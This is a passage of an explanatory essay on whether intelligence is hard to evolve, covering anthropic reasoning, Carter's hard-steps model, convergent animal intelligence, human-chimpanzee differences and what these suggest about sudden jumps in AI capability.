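Whether our existence favours either scenario depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which philosophers still dispute.

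### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their reference class, the group they count themselves among, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, observers should also treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist, other things being equal.

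Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into the other rooms. You know all this, and then learn that your room number is 10 or lower.

Under self-sampling, you should at first consider heads and tails equally likely, since you would be in one of the rooms either way. Learning your room number then makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone has a number that low after heads, but only one person in a hundred does after tails. The probability of heads is therefore 100/101, or about 99%.

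Under self-indication, you should start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. The low room number then favours heads by a factor of 100, as before, and the two factors cancel.

| Rule | Chance of heads before you see the number | Chance of heads after you see it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 50% | 99% |
| Self-indication | 1% | 50% |

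The rules give the same result for the room number and differ only on whether existing at all is evidence. That difference leads to very different conclusions about intelligence. Under self-sampling, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, then in both scenarios every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Our existence is therefore equally probable in both and leaves the odds unchanged. Under self-indication, our existence multiplies the odds in favour of Non-hard Intelligence by 10^1000, because it produces that many times more planets with people like us. Even if all the biological evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, the odds against it would still be 10^976 to one.

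Shulman supports self-indication with the example of a radio station that tosses a coin. After heads, it phones one number chosen at random from the directory, and after tails, it phones a hundred. If your phone rings, you should think tails is far more likely. Under self-indication, being alive is evidence in much the same way as getting the call. One reason to doubt the comparison is that people who aren't called still exist and could notice that they weren't, whereas someone who was never created couldn't notice anything.

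Self-indication also has consequences that most people find hard to accept. If you think there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like you, the rule makes you certain that it does. It would also settle, with almost no evidence from biology, how hard intelligence is to evolve.

Self-indication doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, however. It counts only observers who, like us, live on an old planet and see no sign of aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, most civilisations would arise on young planets, and an earlier one might have settled Earth before humans could evolve. Shulman and Bostrom think that self-indication is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not with a rate anywhere near as low as one planet in 10^1000.

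Self-sampling has a problem too, because its result can change with the choice of reference class. If the class includes only people who already know that they are in rooms 1 to 10, they learn nothing from their room number and the chance of heads stays at 50%. There is no agreed way to choose the class. But under self-sampling the answer depends on what happened in evolution, so the details of Earth's history matter much more to people who accept self-sampling than to people who accept self-indication.

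### Clever animals outside our ancestry

Under self-sampling, the best evidence comes from traits that humans didn't need. Suppose echolocation exists on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, and both possibilities seem equally likely at first. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

The selection effect guarantees that everything human intelligence required evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of it evolved again in another lineage. Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of the same trait in separate lineages, is therefore better evidence of how easily intelligence evolves than our own brains are.

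Octopuses are the example most distantly related to humans. Their last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Earthworms also descend from it. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools, remember what they learn and communicate by visual signals.

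Corvids, the family that includes crows, separated from our line much later but still long before there were primates. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves to hunt insects, and corvids hide food and deceive others that might steal it. Elephants, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that ranks elephants with the great apes.

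Judging by these animals, evolution on Earth seems to produce complex learning and tool use fairly readily from a worm, so a sceptic has less reason to think they were the improbable part of human evolution. This lowers the probability that intelligence is hard to evolve, though perhaps not by much. A sceptic might have started with a 50% chance that it is hard, divided equally among five possible bottlenecks. If convergent evolution rules out one of them, that chance falls to 40/90, or 44%.

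### Separate circuits in birds and mammals

The crow is a weaker example if birds and mammals inherited the important brain circuits from a common ancestor, because those circuits would then have evolved only once. Science published two relevant papers in February 2025.

In both birds and mammals, information from the senses passes through the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the neocortex. Both process it with a similar circuit, in which an input neuron receives signals from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain. An integrating neuron then combines the signals, and an output neuron sends the result elsewhere. Biologists have argued for decades about whether the last common ancestor of birds and mammals, which lived about 320 million years ago, already had this circuit.

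Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared how the circuit develops in chicks, mice and geckos. They injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that marks newly formed neurons, then looked at where those neurons ended up. In one of the two chick structures they studied, the input neurons form first, whereas in mice other cortical neurons form before them. The last neurons to form become integrating neurons in mice but take no part in the chick's circuit. The excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, also come from a different region of the embryonic brain and mature into different types. The researchers conclude that the circuits evolved separately and converged on a similar function. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different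 developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats.

*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* catalogues the types of neuron in chickens, mice and reptiles, with a similar result. Outside the regions around the hippocampus, the excitatory neurons have diverged. Some bird neurons still resemble neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex, but this resemblance may not reflect a common origin, because the paper also shows that two parts of the bird pallium begin in different places and come to use similar genes late in development.

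Both papers also found that birds and mammals share most of their inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons. If the common ancestor had a stroke of luck, it could have been the evolution of these neurons. The papers studied sensory circuits in animals that nobody considers especially clever, so their results reveal little about how a crow plans. Still, the results make it less likely that crows and people owe their intelligence to a single lucky circuit.

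### What clever animals can't rule out

Octopuses, crows and humans all inherited neurons from a common ancestor, a worm. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, so they might have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. The feature that was hard to evolve could also be much less visible than a neuron. Mayr used eyes as his example of an easy trait because they evolved many times. But all eyes depend on light-sensitive proteins called opsins and on shared regulatory genes such as PAX6, which the common ancestor of animals with eyes already had. Eyes may therefore be easy to evolve only for that ancestor's descendants, and the same may be true of clever brains.

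These animals may also be like chess programs, clever in a way that doesn't extend further. An octopus brain might rely on methods that work well for hunting crabs but could never be built up into human-level intelligence. No other lineage has independently reached the human level, so convergence provides no direct evidence about how easily the final steps evolve.

The absence of a second species with human-level intelligence is very weak evidence that the last part was hard, because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, the first species to complete it may prevent others from doing so. Humans have caused mass extinctions and firmly occupy the position of dominant tool-user. If that is what usually happens, nearly every civilisation will find no intelligent rivals on its planet, however easy intelligence is to evolve. But this preemption can't explain why the first such species took about four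 billion years to appear.

### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that the four billion years intelligence took to evolve is about as long as Earth stays habitable. The Sun is slowly getting brighter and will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion years. This coincidence is odd because, as *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* explains, different processes drive the evolution of life and the ageing of stars, so their timescales ought to be unrelated.

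Carter considered how long intelligence would typically take to evolve on a planet like ours if the planet stayed habitable indefinitely. If it typically took far less time than a planet's actual habitable life, we should have appeared on a much younger Earth. The two times could be about equal, but only by coincidence, since intelligence might have taken almost any length of time to evolve. Carter preferred the third possibility, that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than planets stay habitable. Most planets would then never produce it, and the few that did would usually produce it late. Our late arrival would therefore be a sign that intelligence is rare.

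Carter proposed that evolution had to get through a small number of hard steps, innovations so unlikely that the expected wait for each exceeds the planet's habitable life. To show how such steps look in hindsight, the economist Robin Hanson imagines someone with one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open on average. Almost everyone fails, and we hear only about the successes. In his example of a success, the locks took about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The three hardest took nearly the same time, although the last takes a hundred times as long as the third on average. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take only about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the attempts that succeed.

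The same reasoning gives a formula for the number of steps. During a period much shorter than its expected wait, a hard step is about equally likely to happen at any moment. If we look only at planets where all n steps happened within a habitable window of length T, the times of the steps are like n points scattered at random along the window. The points divide it into n + 1 gaps, which all have the same average length:

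expected gap = T/(n + 1)

The last gap is the time left after intelligence appears. If the window is 5.5 billion years long and 1 billion years remain, then 5.5/(n + 1) = 1, where n is the number of hard steps. This gives n = 4.5, which suggests there were four or five.

Estimates of the number of hard steps have changed along with forecasts of how long Earth will stay habitable. Carter assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily, about ten billion years, and concluded that there were only one or two hard steps. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) cites later estimates of four steps and of five or six, and one analysis in which up to twelve were still consistent with the timing.

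The range is so wide because we have data from only one planet. In this model, the probability that intelligence appears by time t, given that it appears at all, is (t/T)^n. With 1.1 billion of the 5.5 billion years left, t/T is 0.8. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, 21% (0.8^7) of planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. With twenty steps the figure is about 1%, and with a hundred it is about one in five billion. A single hard step also fits well enough, since intelligence would then appear as late as it did on Earth 20% of the time.

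We therefore can't use the timing to tell how hard each step was, but we can use it to rule out a large number of very hard steps. If the brain had evolved through hundreds of improvements that each had almost no chance of happening, we should have appeared just before the Earth became uninhabitable.

### How rare the timing makes intelligence

Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues reversed Carter's calculation by choosing the transitions in advance and asking how long each should be expected to take, given when it happened. One version has three transitions: the origin of life 3.8 billion years ago, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells, including all plants and animals) 1.8 billion years ago, and human intelligence about now. To assume as little as possible, they started by treating the expected wait for each transition as equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from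 the time a fast bacterium takes to divide up to 10^19 years.

On those assumptions alone, there was a 27% probability that a planet like Earth had a better than 1% chance of completing all three transitions in time. Including the actual dates and correcting for the selection effect lowered that probability to 0.2%. There was a 94% probability that the chance was below one in a trillion.

The dates make quick and reliable evolution unlikely, but the "one in a trillion" figure reflects the starting assumptions as much as the fossil record. A transition that took two billion years on Earth almost certainly doesn't take a million years on average. But the dates fit an average wait of a hundred billion years about as well as one of a hundred trillion, because in either case we could only find ourselves on a planet where the transition happened unusually early. The probability given to extremely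 long waits therefore depends on how long a wait Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed at the start. To keep even a 10% probability that all three transitions have a better than one in ten chance, they would have had to assume that none takes more than about 40 billion years on average, a limit they consider unreasonably low.

The result also applies to the three transitions together. If complex cells are a one-in-a-trillion accident, civilisations are very rare, even if every planet with animals goes on to produce one. Evidence that a transition happened twice would suggest that it isn't extremely unlikely. Multicellular life, for example, arose independently more than 40 times, so it can't be astronomically unlikely. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues acknowledge that anyone who accepts self-indication would reject the whole conclusion. When they weighted each set of waiting times by its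 chance of producing intelligent life, the extremely long waits disappeared.

### Whether Earth was ready any sooner

Carter dismissed the idea that intelligence is easy to evolve but was delayed for billions of years, because he could think of no particular reason for the delay. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) reply in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that geologists can suggest several reasons.

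Their main example is oxygen. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere long-term, judging by the highest permanent settlements. The atmosphere didn't reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, so people could have lived on Earth for only the last 9% of its history. An open fire needs about 88% of today's level, which the atmosphere probably reached around the same time. Complex cells need far less, but even that much was probably missing for roughly the first half of Earth's history. On this account, the major innovations came late because the environment didn't allow them earlier.

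Mills and colleagues also have to explain why the usual candidates for hard steps seem to have happened only once. These are the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. One explanation is that other lineages made the same innovation and died out without leaving a trace. Complex cells have acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria at least twice. The first known event, more than a billion years ago, produced the structures now found in plants and algae, and biologists long thought it was the only one. The second took place only about 90 to 140 million years ago, when an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own from a different bacterium. Three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the amoebas had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about the second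 event.

An innovation may also prevent its own repetition. The first organisms to use it can take up all the available living space, or they can change the planet. Photosynthesis, for instance, filled the air with oxygen, and life probably couldn't start in such an atmosphere. Mills and his colleagues therefore think that the fact that an innovation happened only once is poor evidence that it was improbable. They propose this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted it.

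Their account explains why humans didn't appear two billion years ago, but it doesn't fully explain Carter's coincidence. Oxygen could have taken a tenth as long to build up, or a hundred times as long, so we still need a reason why it took about as long as Earth stays habitable. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues had also tested a version of the oxygen explanation. They assumed that land vertebrates couldn't appear until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence couldn't evolve before land vertebrates did. More than 60% of the probability still went to chances below one in a trillion. Finally, the oxygen came from photosynthesis, so if photosynthesis was a fluke, the suitable environment was too.

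Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two explanations. After each hard step, the planet may need a long time to change before the next one becomes possible. If these delays add up to D, the expected time left becomes

(T − D)/(n + 1)

Watson uses a window of about 5.7 billion years, with humans appearing four fifths of the way through, which leaves about 1.14 billion years. This gives four hard steps if there were no delays, or 2.7 (so two or three) if delays took 1.5 billion years. Watson's candidates are photosynthesis, complex cells and humans themselves. *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a response to Mills and his colleagues, similarly finds that about three to nine hard steps fit most of the record, or fewer if delays used some of the time.

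Telescopes may be able to test part of this. If photosynthesis is a hard step, almost no other planet should have an oxygen-rich atmosphere, whereas many old Earth-like planets should if Mills and his colleagues are right. Oxygen can also form without life, so Watson suggests looking for methane alongside it, since the two gases react and something must keep replacing them. Finding such planets would count strongly against one of Watson's hard steps, but it wouldn't show whether anything on them could think.

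### Where a hard step could still be

The timing also limits how much luck recent human evolution could have involved. Suppose there were four hard steps, the last being the appearance of humans, and the other three were scattered over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of those three came after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, about six million years ago, is 3 × 6/4,500, or 0.4%. So there may have been one hard step between apes and humans, but almost certainly not two.

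Even one hard step looks somewhat unlikely. Suppose animals about as clever as dolphins or apes first appeared 100 million years ago and will be able to live on Earth for another billion years. If the last step, from those animals to humans, was hard, it was about equally likely to come at any point in those 1.1 billion years, so the chance of it coming in the first 100 million was one in eleven. If the step usually takes less than 100 million years, we would expect it to come that early. The timing therefore favours an easy last step by about eleven to one. However, nobody knows when sufficiently clever animals first appeared. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years. If we start the clock 500 million years ago, the same calculation favours an easy last step by only three to one.

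Convergence makes a hard step between the worm and the crow unlikely, unless crows and octopuses think in ways that could never lead to human intelligence. For the period before the worm, the evidence rules out little more than a large number of hard steps. Life, photosynthesis, complex cells and the first neurons could each have been nearly impossible. Shulman thinks luck in these early stages matters less to people trying to build intelligent machines, since they already have computers and don't need to invent multicellular life. They can also dissect and study simple nervous systems.

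One kind of early luck would matter a great deal to engineers. The worm-like ancestor of octopuses, crows and humans may have had a rare type of nervous system that happened to be easy to extend. All three would have inherited that advantage, so the fact that they evolved intelligence separately couldn't reveal it. The timing might not reveal it either. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case where nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but nearly always of a kind that can't be developed very far. The first kind to evolve fills the available niches and keeps better kinds from getting started. Intelligence would then be very rare, yet it would appear on the usual schedule on the few planets with the right kind of nervous system. Engineers could get stuck with a poor design in the same way, although they can abandon it and start again more easily than evolution can.

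## What separates humans from chimpanzees: brain size, better algorithms or culture

Humans and chimpanzees split from a common ancestor about six million years ago, or 240,000 generations of 25 years. That is a short time for evolution to redesign a brain, yet humans have since landed on the Moon. Whatever changed in the human line must have been very effective, and identifying it affects how much we should expect from intelligence beyond the human level.

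If a human is roughly a chimpanzee with more neurons, then extra neurons add a great deal of ability, and engineers can keep adding computing power long after a skull would have run out of room. If the important change was a better design, a larger machine might achieve little until somebody finds the next improvement. If people get most of their abilities from knowledge that earlier generations left them, a single human brain may not be far ahead of a single chimpanzee brain. A machine with a similar lead over humans in brainpower alone would then gain much less than the gap between human and chimpanzee achievements, such as the Moon landing, suggests.

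### A primate brain with three times the neurons

An African elephant's brain is about three times as large as a human's, so size alone can't be what matters. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by breaking brain tissue into an even suspension and counting cell nuclei in small samples. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in an elephant's brain, three times the human figure. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. Only about 5.6 billion were in the cerebral cortex, where humans have around 16 billion.

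Humans also have the most neurons in total of any primate. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives about 86 billion for humans, 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. Its ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere is also normal, and some other primates have a higher one. On this evidence, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Its size may have become possible because human ancestors overcame the energy limit that constrains other apes.

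The popular figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the true number could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. If the chimpanzee estimate is right, humans would then have between 2.2 and 3.5 times as many neurons as chimpanzees.

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that a difference of degree, such as having three times as many neurons, can produce a difference of kind, such as the ability to do algebra. They use "information capacity" to mean how much information a brain can store, and pass between systems such as memory and attention, in a given time. An animal that can hold only three items in mind will miss the pattern in ABAB however long it practises, because noticing it requires holding four. Expanding a memory from three yes-or-no items to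 nine also raises the number of sequences it can distinguish from 8 to 512.

Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a puzzle-box experiment in which some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-stage and two-stage solutions by watching, but only children aged three and four copied the three-stage ones. Cantlon and Piantadosi also criticise "silver bullet" theories, which trace human intelligence to one special adaptation, such as grammar or an understanding of other minds. An adaptation for grammar wouldn't explain tool use or mathematics.

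Variation among people is a problem for the view that the number of neurons alone explains human intelligence. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies of the cortex, and in each the highest individual count was at least twice the lowest. Some of this may be measurement error. But if healthy adults really differ twofold, and nearly all of them can talk, a threefold difference between species explains less than it seems to. Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at about 0.3, so size would account for roughly 9% of the variation in IQ, and good childhood nutrition may raise both. Cantlon and Piantadosi avoid the problem by making no claim about differences within a species.

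### Why Yudkowsky credits better algorithms

Yudkowsky thinks more neurons alone would not have produced human intelligence. The size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection, so if an *Australopithecus* brain enlarged four times had been a human brain, humans should have evolved much sooner. If selection enlarged the brain by just 0.1% per generation, a fourfold increase would take ln(4)/0.001, or about 1,390 generations, roughly 35,000 years. The guppy breeders changed brain size faster than 0.1% per generation, whereas human ancestors took millions of years. Yudkowsky infers that most of the difference lies in how the brain works.

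The calculation assumes that a faster increase in brain size would have been an advantage. If bigger brains became advantageous only as ancestors found richer food or had more to learn, brain size would have increased slowly regardless of the brain's algorithms. The slow pace is therefore compatible with all three explanations.

Anatomy doesn't settle the question either. Cantlon and Piantadosi say there is no genetic evidence for dedicated human circuits for language or for reasoning about other minds, and that even the prefrontal cortex seems mostly to have grown larger. This counts against elaborate new circuitry. But a small change in how neurons learn could matter a great deal without changing their number or layout, and nobody can examine how the brains of extinct species learned.

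On Yudkowsky's account, brain size would still have mattered, because an algorithm needs something to run on. If human ancestors had been limited to brains the size of a spider's, each improvement to the algorithm would have helped so little that it would probably never have spread.

### Knowledge that outlives its inventor

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information within communities and across generations, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023). Few people who use boats or algebra could have invented them. In most other species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that a generation of animals may go through billions of learning steps and pass on only a slight change in its genes.

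Small differences in how accurately individuals copy can have large effects on what a group knows. Suppose each generation copies a skill correctly with probability p. The skill then lasts 1/(1 − p) generations on average, which is 10 generations at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A group that invents one useful skill every ten generations will have, on average, one such skill at a time at 90% accuracy, two at 95% and ten at 99%.

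Muthukrishna and colleagues, including Henrich, built a simulation in which accumulated knowledge favours larger brains. It starts with 50 groups of ten individuals who know nothing and don't learn from each other. A bigger brain lowers an individual's chance of survival but can hold more knowledge, which raises that chance. The young learn by themselves or from a parent. If a longer youth evolves, they can also learn from the most knowledgeable adults in their group. Knowledge lets the environment support larger groups, which have more knowledge to learn from, and this favours even bigger brains.

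This loop keeps accelerating, as it may have done in humans, only under narrow conditions. Copying has to be accurate relative to how well individuals learn alone, and learners need access to people who know different amounts. Someone must also discover something useful before copying can help. A species that has come to depend on culture must maintain both its knowledge and its copying accuracy, or selection will shrink its brain again.

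In *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, Markov and Markov (2020) found a similar loop in a separate simulation of a social species that occasionally invents useful but mentally demanding behaviour. The loop was more likely to start when some behaviours benefited individuals and others benefited the group.

These simulations show that culture could have driven brain growth, but they don't show that it did. They also allow for individual intelligence to have mattered. A person who copies a skill with 99% accuracy instead of 90% may not seem much cleverer in a test, but their descendants keep the skill ten times as long. Brain size, better algorithms and culture could all have contributed, with modest changes in the brain helping mainly by letting groups accumulate more skills.

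### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) set out to test the cultural account against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence, in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. If humans have more general intelligence, young children should outperform apes at everything. If humans have instead evolved special skills for learning from others, there should be an age, before school has had much influence, when children outperform apes only at social tasks.

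The researchers gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. Each participant took three to five hours to finish them. The physical tasks involved tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and understanding causes. The social tasks involved copying a solution, using gestures to find hidden food, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

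| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The totals fit the cultural prediction very well, but they depend heavily on two short tasks. One was a single trial of using a stick to pull in a reward, which 74% of chimpanzees and 23% of children managed. Without it, the children's causality score rises to 80% and the chimpanzees' falls to 63%. The other task was three trials of social learning. Without it, the children's lead on the social tasks shrinks from about 39 points to 20. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the children did better on the causal tasks that didn't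 involve using a tool, and that the distinctively human skill might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that the groups differed in much more than species. The children had grown up with people pointing things out to them every day, unlike most captive apes. The apes were also older, between 3 and 21 years, and took the tests in cages. In an earlier study of pointing, two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children.

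Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Their apes had lived in close contact with people, and the children were shyer than the apes about new people and objects. If upbringing explains much of the gap, the study is weaker evidence for evolved social skills, but it would still suggest that what others teach an individual matters a lot.

*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that macaques and baboons later scored much like great apes on the same tests, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports the same of ravens on an adapted version. Brain size may matter little for these abilities, or the tests may be too coarse to detect differences in general intelligence. If they are too coarse, the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on the physical tasks doesn't mean much. The original study is better evidence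 that small children are exceptional at copying than that they are otherwise no cleverer than apes.

### Whether the jump can happen again

If culture explains most of the gap, then humans gained enormously from becoming able to accumulate knowledge, and that gain can happen only once. Yudkowsky sets out this objection to his own view at length. He compares it to dividing up an investment portfolio's 20% return, where a larger share from stocks leaves a smaller share from bonds. Similarly, the more writing and large populations contributed to the Moon landing, the less of it bigger brains and better algorithms can explain.

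One answer is that these causes can't be fully separated. Chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years, even with a device that passed skills directly from one brain to another. But no single human brain discovered electricity and put it to use either. This answer still leaves a threshold between chimpanzees and humans.

Yudkowsky's main reply is that humans may have only just crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge through culture. People can convey only a small part of what they know through speech, and a skilled surgeon can't teach someone surgery in an afternoon. AI systems could copy themselves and share complete skills directly.

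The objector can answer that the first step, from sharing nothing to sharing a little, may have brought most of the benefit. If a group's shared knowledge equals its population multiplied by the fraction of each member's thinking that others can build on, a thousand people who share 1% have 10 units, more than a hundred million who share nothing. But a hundred million who share 1% have a million units, a thousand times as many as a thousand people who share everything.

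The formula for copying skills gives the opposite result. Raising accuracy from 0% to 1% barely extends the life of a skill, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% extends it from 100 generations to 1,000. Which calculation is closer to the truth depends on whether a group is limited more by having too few minds or by losing its discoveries. Yudkowsky asks why the printing press and the industrial revolution that followed it brought so much more if speech and writing had already brought most of the gain. History suggests that better sharing kept bringing gains. It is weaker evidence about bigger brains, since people's brains hardly changed in those centuries.

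Another version of the objection is that a mind able to grasp things like the number thirty-seven, which chimpanzees can't, could perhaps understand anything in principle. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) includes a fictional theorem to this effect. The idea resembles a result in computer science, that a simple universal computer can run any program a more complicated one can, given enough time and memory.

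Yudkowsky finds this version much weaker. A person with endless patience and paper could simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand the linear algebra the simulated von Neumann was doing. Many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, so human minds evidently can't form every useful concept.

He accepts that human ancestors crossed thresholds, but doubts that so young a species is already 99% of the way past them, and doubts even more that none remain. This is a judgement about what is likely, and he concedes that a claimed one-time gain is hard to confirm or refute from records of growth.

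### What evolution was selecting for

In a 2018 blog post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether the jump from apes to humans is much evidence for sudden jumps in AI. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to accumulate culture, because a chimpanzee's survival depends little on them. Simple changes that would greatly improve these abilities could therefore have gone unused for a long time. Once circumstances changed and the abilities became useful, they could improve very quickly.

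Christiano adds that selection acts on individuals, so it might barely favor a mutation that made its bearer better at passing knowledge to the next generation, even if the group benefited greatly. But AI developers try to make each system as useful as they can, so he expects AI's usefulness to rise fairly steadily.

Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, calls this the changing selection pressures argument and splits it into two claims. The first, which Ngo gives a 50% probability, is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second, which Ngo gives 30%, is that people will keep finding and using all the simple, powerful improvements to AI. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%, though Ngo stresses that the figures are rough.

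Ngo considers three possible main reasons why other animals have so little culture. Ngo gives a 45% chance to Christiano's view that selection did not favour it directly, 40% to culture being of little use to animals without strong memory and social skills, and 15% to it being too complicated for them to evolve. In either of the last two cases, an important ability becomes valuable, or possible, only once others are in place, so AI could improve suddenly even if its developers had been aiming at usefulness all along. Ngo cites experiments suggesting that the value of culture rises exponentially with the accuracy of copying, which would produce such a jump.

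Developers can also overlook improvements. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about their limits. If computing power keeps growing in the meantime, an idea found late may bring a bigger jump than it would have earlier. Developers also choose a neural network's training goal rather than design its workings in detail. That goal may miss an ability they would have wanted, much as evolution did.

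*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a reply to Ngo, treats the question in its title as almost settled for chimpanzees. Humans did evolve, so unless an extraordinary mutation changed dozens of things at once, simple changes must have been available. The open question is whether human designers would miss similar changes. Unlike evolution, they can look at humans and see that culture is useful. Ngo answers that even with this example, researchers have learned little about how human intelligence works.

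Christiano's argument weakens the inference from a sudden jump in evolution to a sudden jump in AI. The human case is still relevant, though, because a fairly small change to an ape's brain made an enormous range of abilities possible, whatever evolution was selecting for at the time.

### Enlarging a network without redesigning it

Researchers can make a neural network much larger while leaving its design almost unchanged, an experiment nobody can do on human ancestors. OpenAI did roughly this in 2020 when it followed its language model GPT-2 with GPT-3. GPT-3 was far better than GPT-2 at picking up many tasks from a few examples in its instructions. Cantlon and Piantadosi also use machine-learning models to argue that limits on capacity profoundly affect what a system can learn. So the size account is right that simply enlarging a system can produce abilities that look new.

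GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, whereas humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, so GPT-3's success doesn't show that a threefold increase would be enough. OpenAI was also enlarging a design that came out of decades of research, so scaling up GPT-2 can't show that algorithms matter less than size.

It also doesn't separate size from culture, because a language model learns from text that people have accumulated over centuries. Early humans had to build up knowledge while evolving the ability to use it, and each made the other more valuable. Language models had a vast store of writing from the start, so they are unlikely to repeat the jump that came from both growing together from almost nothing. They could still gain from sharing skills between copies, as Yudkowsky suggests.

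## If more intelligence would pay, why evolution has not supplied it

If intelligence did so much for human ancestors, selection should have kept adding to it. The poster of *why do people think intelligence will be easy* drew a sceptical conclusion from this, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Human dominance depends almost entirely on intelligence, so selection for intelligence was strong.
2. Selection would have continued until further intelligence was no longer worth having.
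3. It stopped at about the present human level.
4. Therefore there is little to gain from intelligence beyond that level.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if the other three statements are true. Selection stops enlarging a brain when the same food would add more fitness elsewhere in the body. That can happen because more thinking would achieve little, or because brains need a lot of food and are dangerous to grow. In the second case, larger brains could evolve if food became easier to get, even if thinking were no more useful than before. The sceptic therefore has to show that more intelligence would have been of little use to humans, and not just that food or space limited the size of their brains.

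### A ceiling for every evolved mind

In a more ambitious version of the argument, human intelligence is a limit for evolved minds everywhere. Miles describes two ceilings on intelligence in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024). Cleverer primates are better at cheating one another, which keeps their groups small. Chimpanzees rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. Small groups can't support the division of labour and the learning across generations that advanced thought requires, so nearly all species stay below the lower ceiling.

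Humans got past it through language and shared ideas, which can hold together nations of strangers. But Miles thinks that group life then depended on culture instead of genes, so selection could no longer make people cleverer. He concludes that intelligent aliens would have an average IQ of about 100, however old their civilisation.

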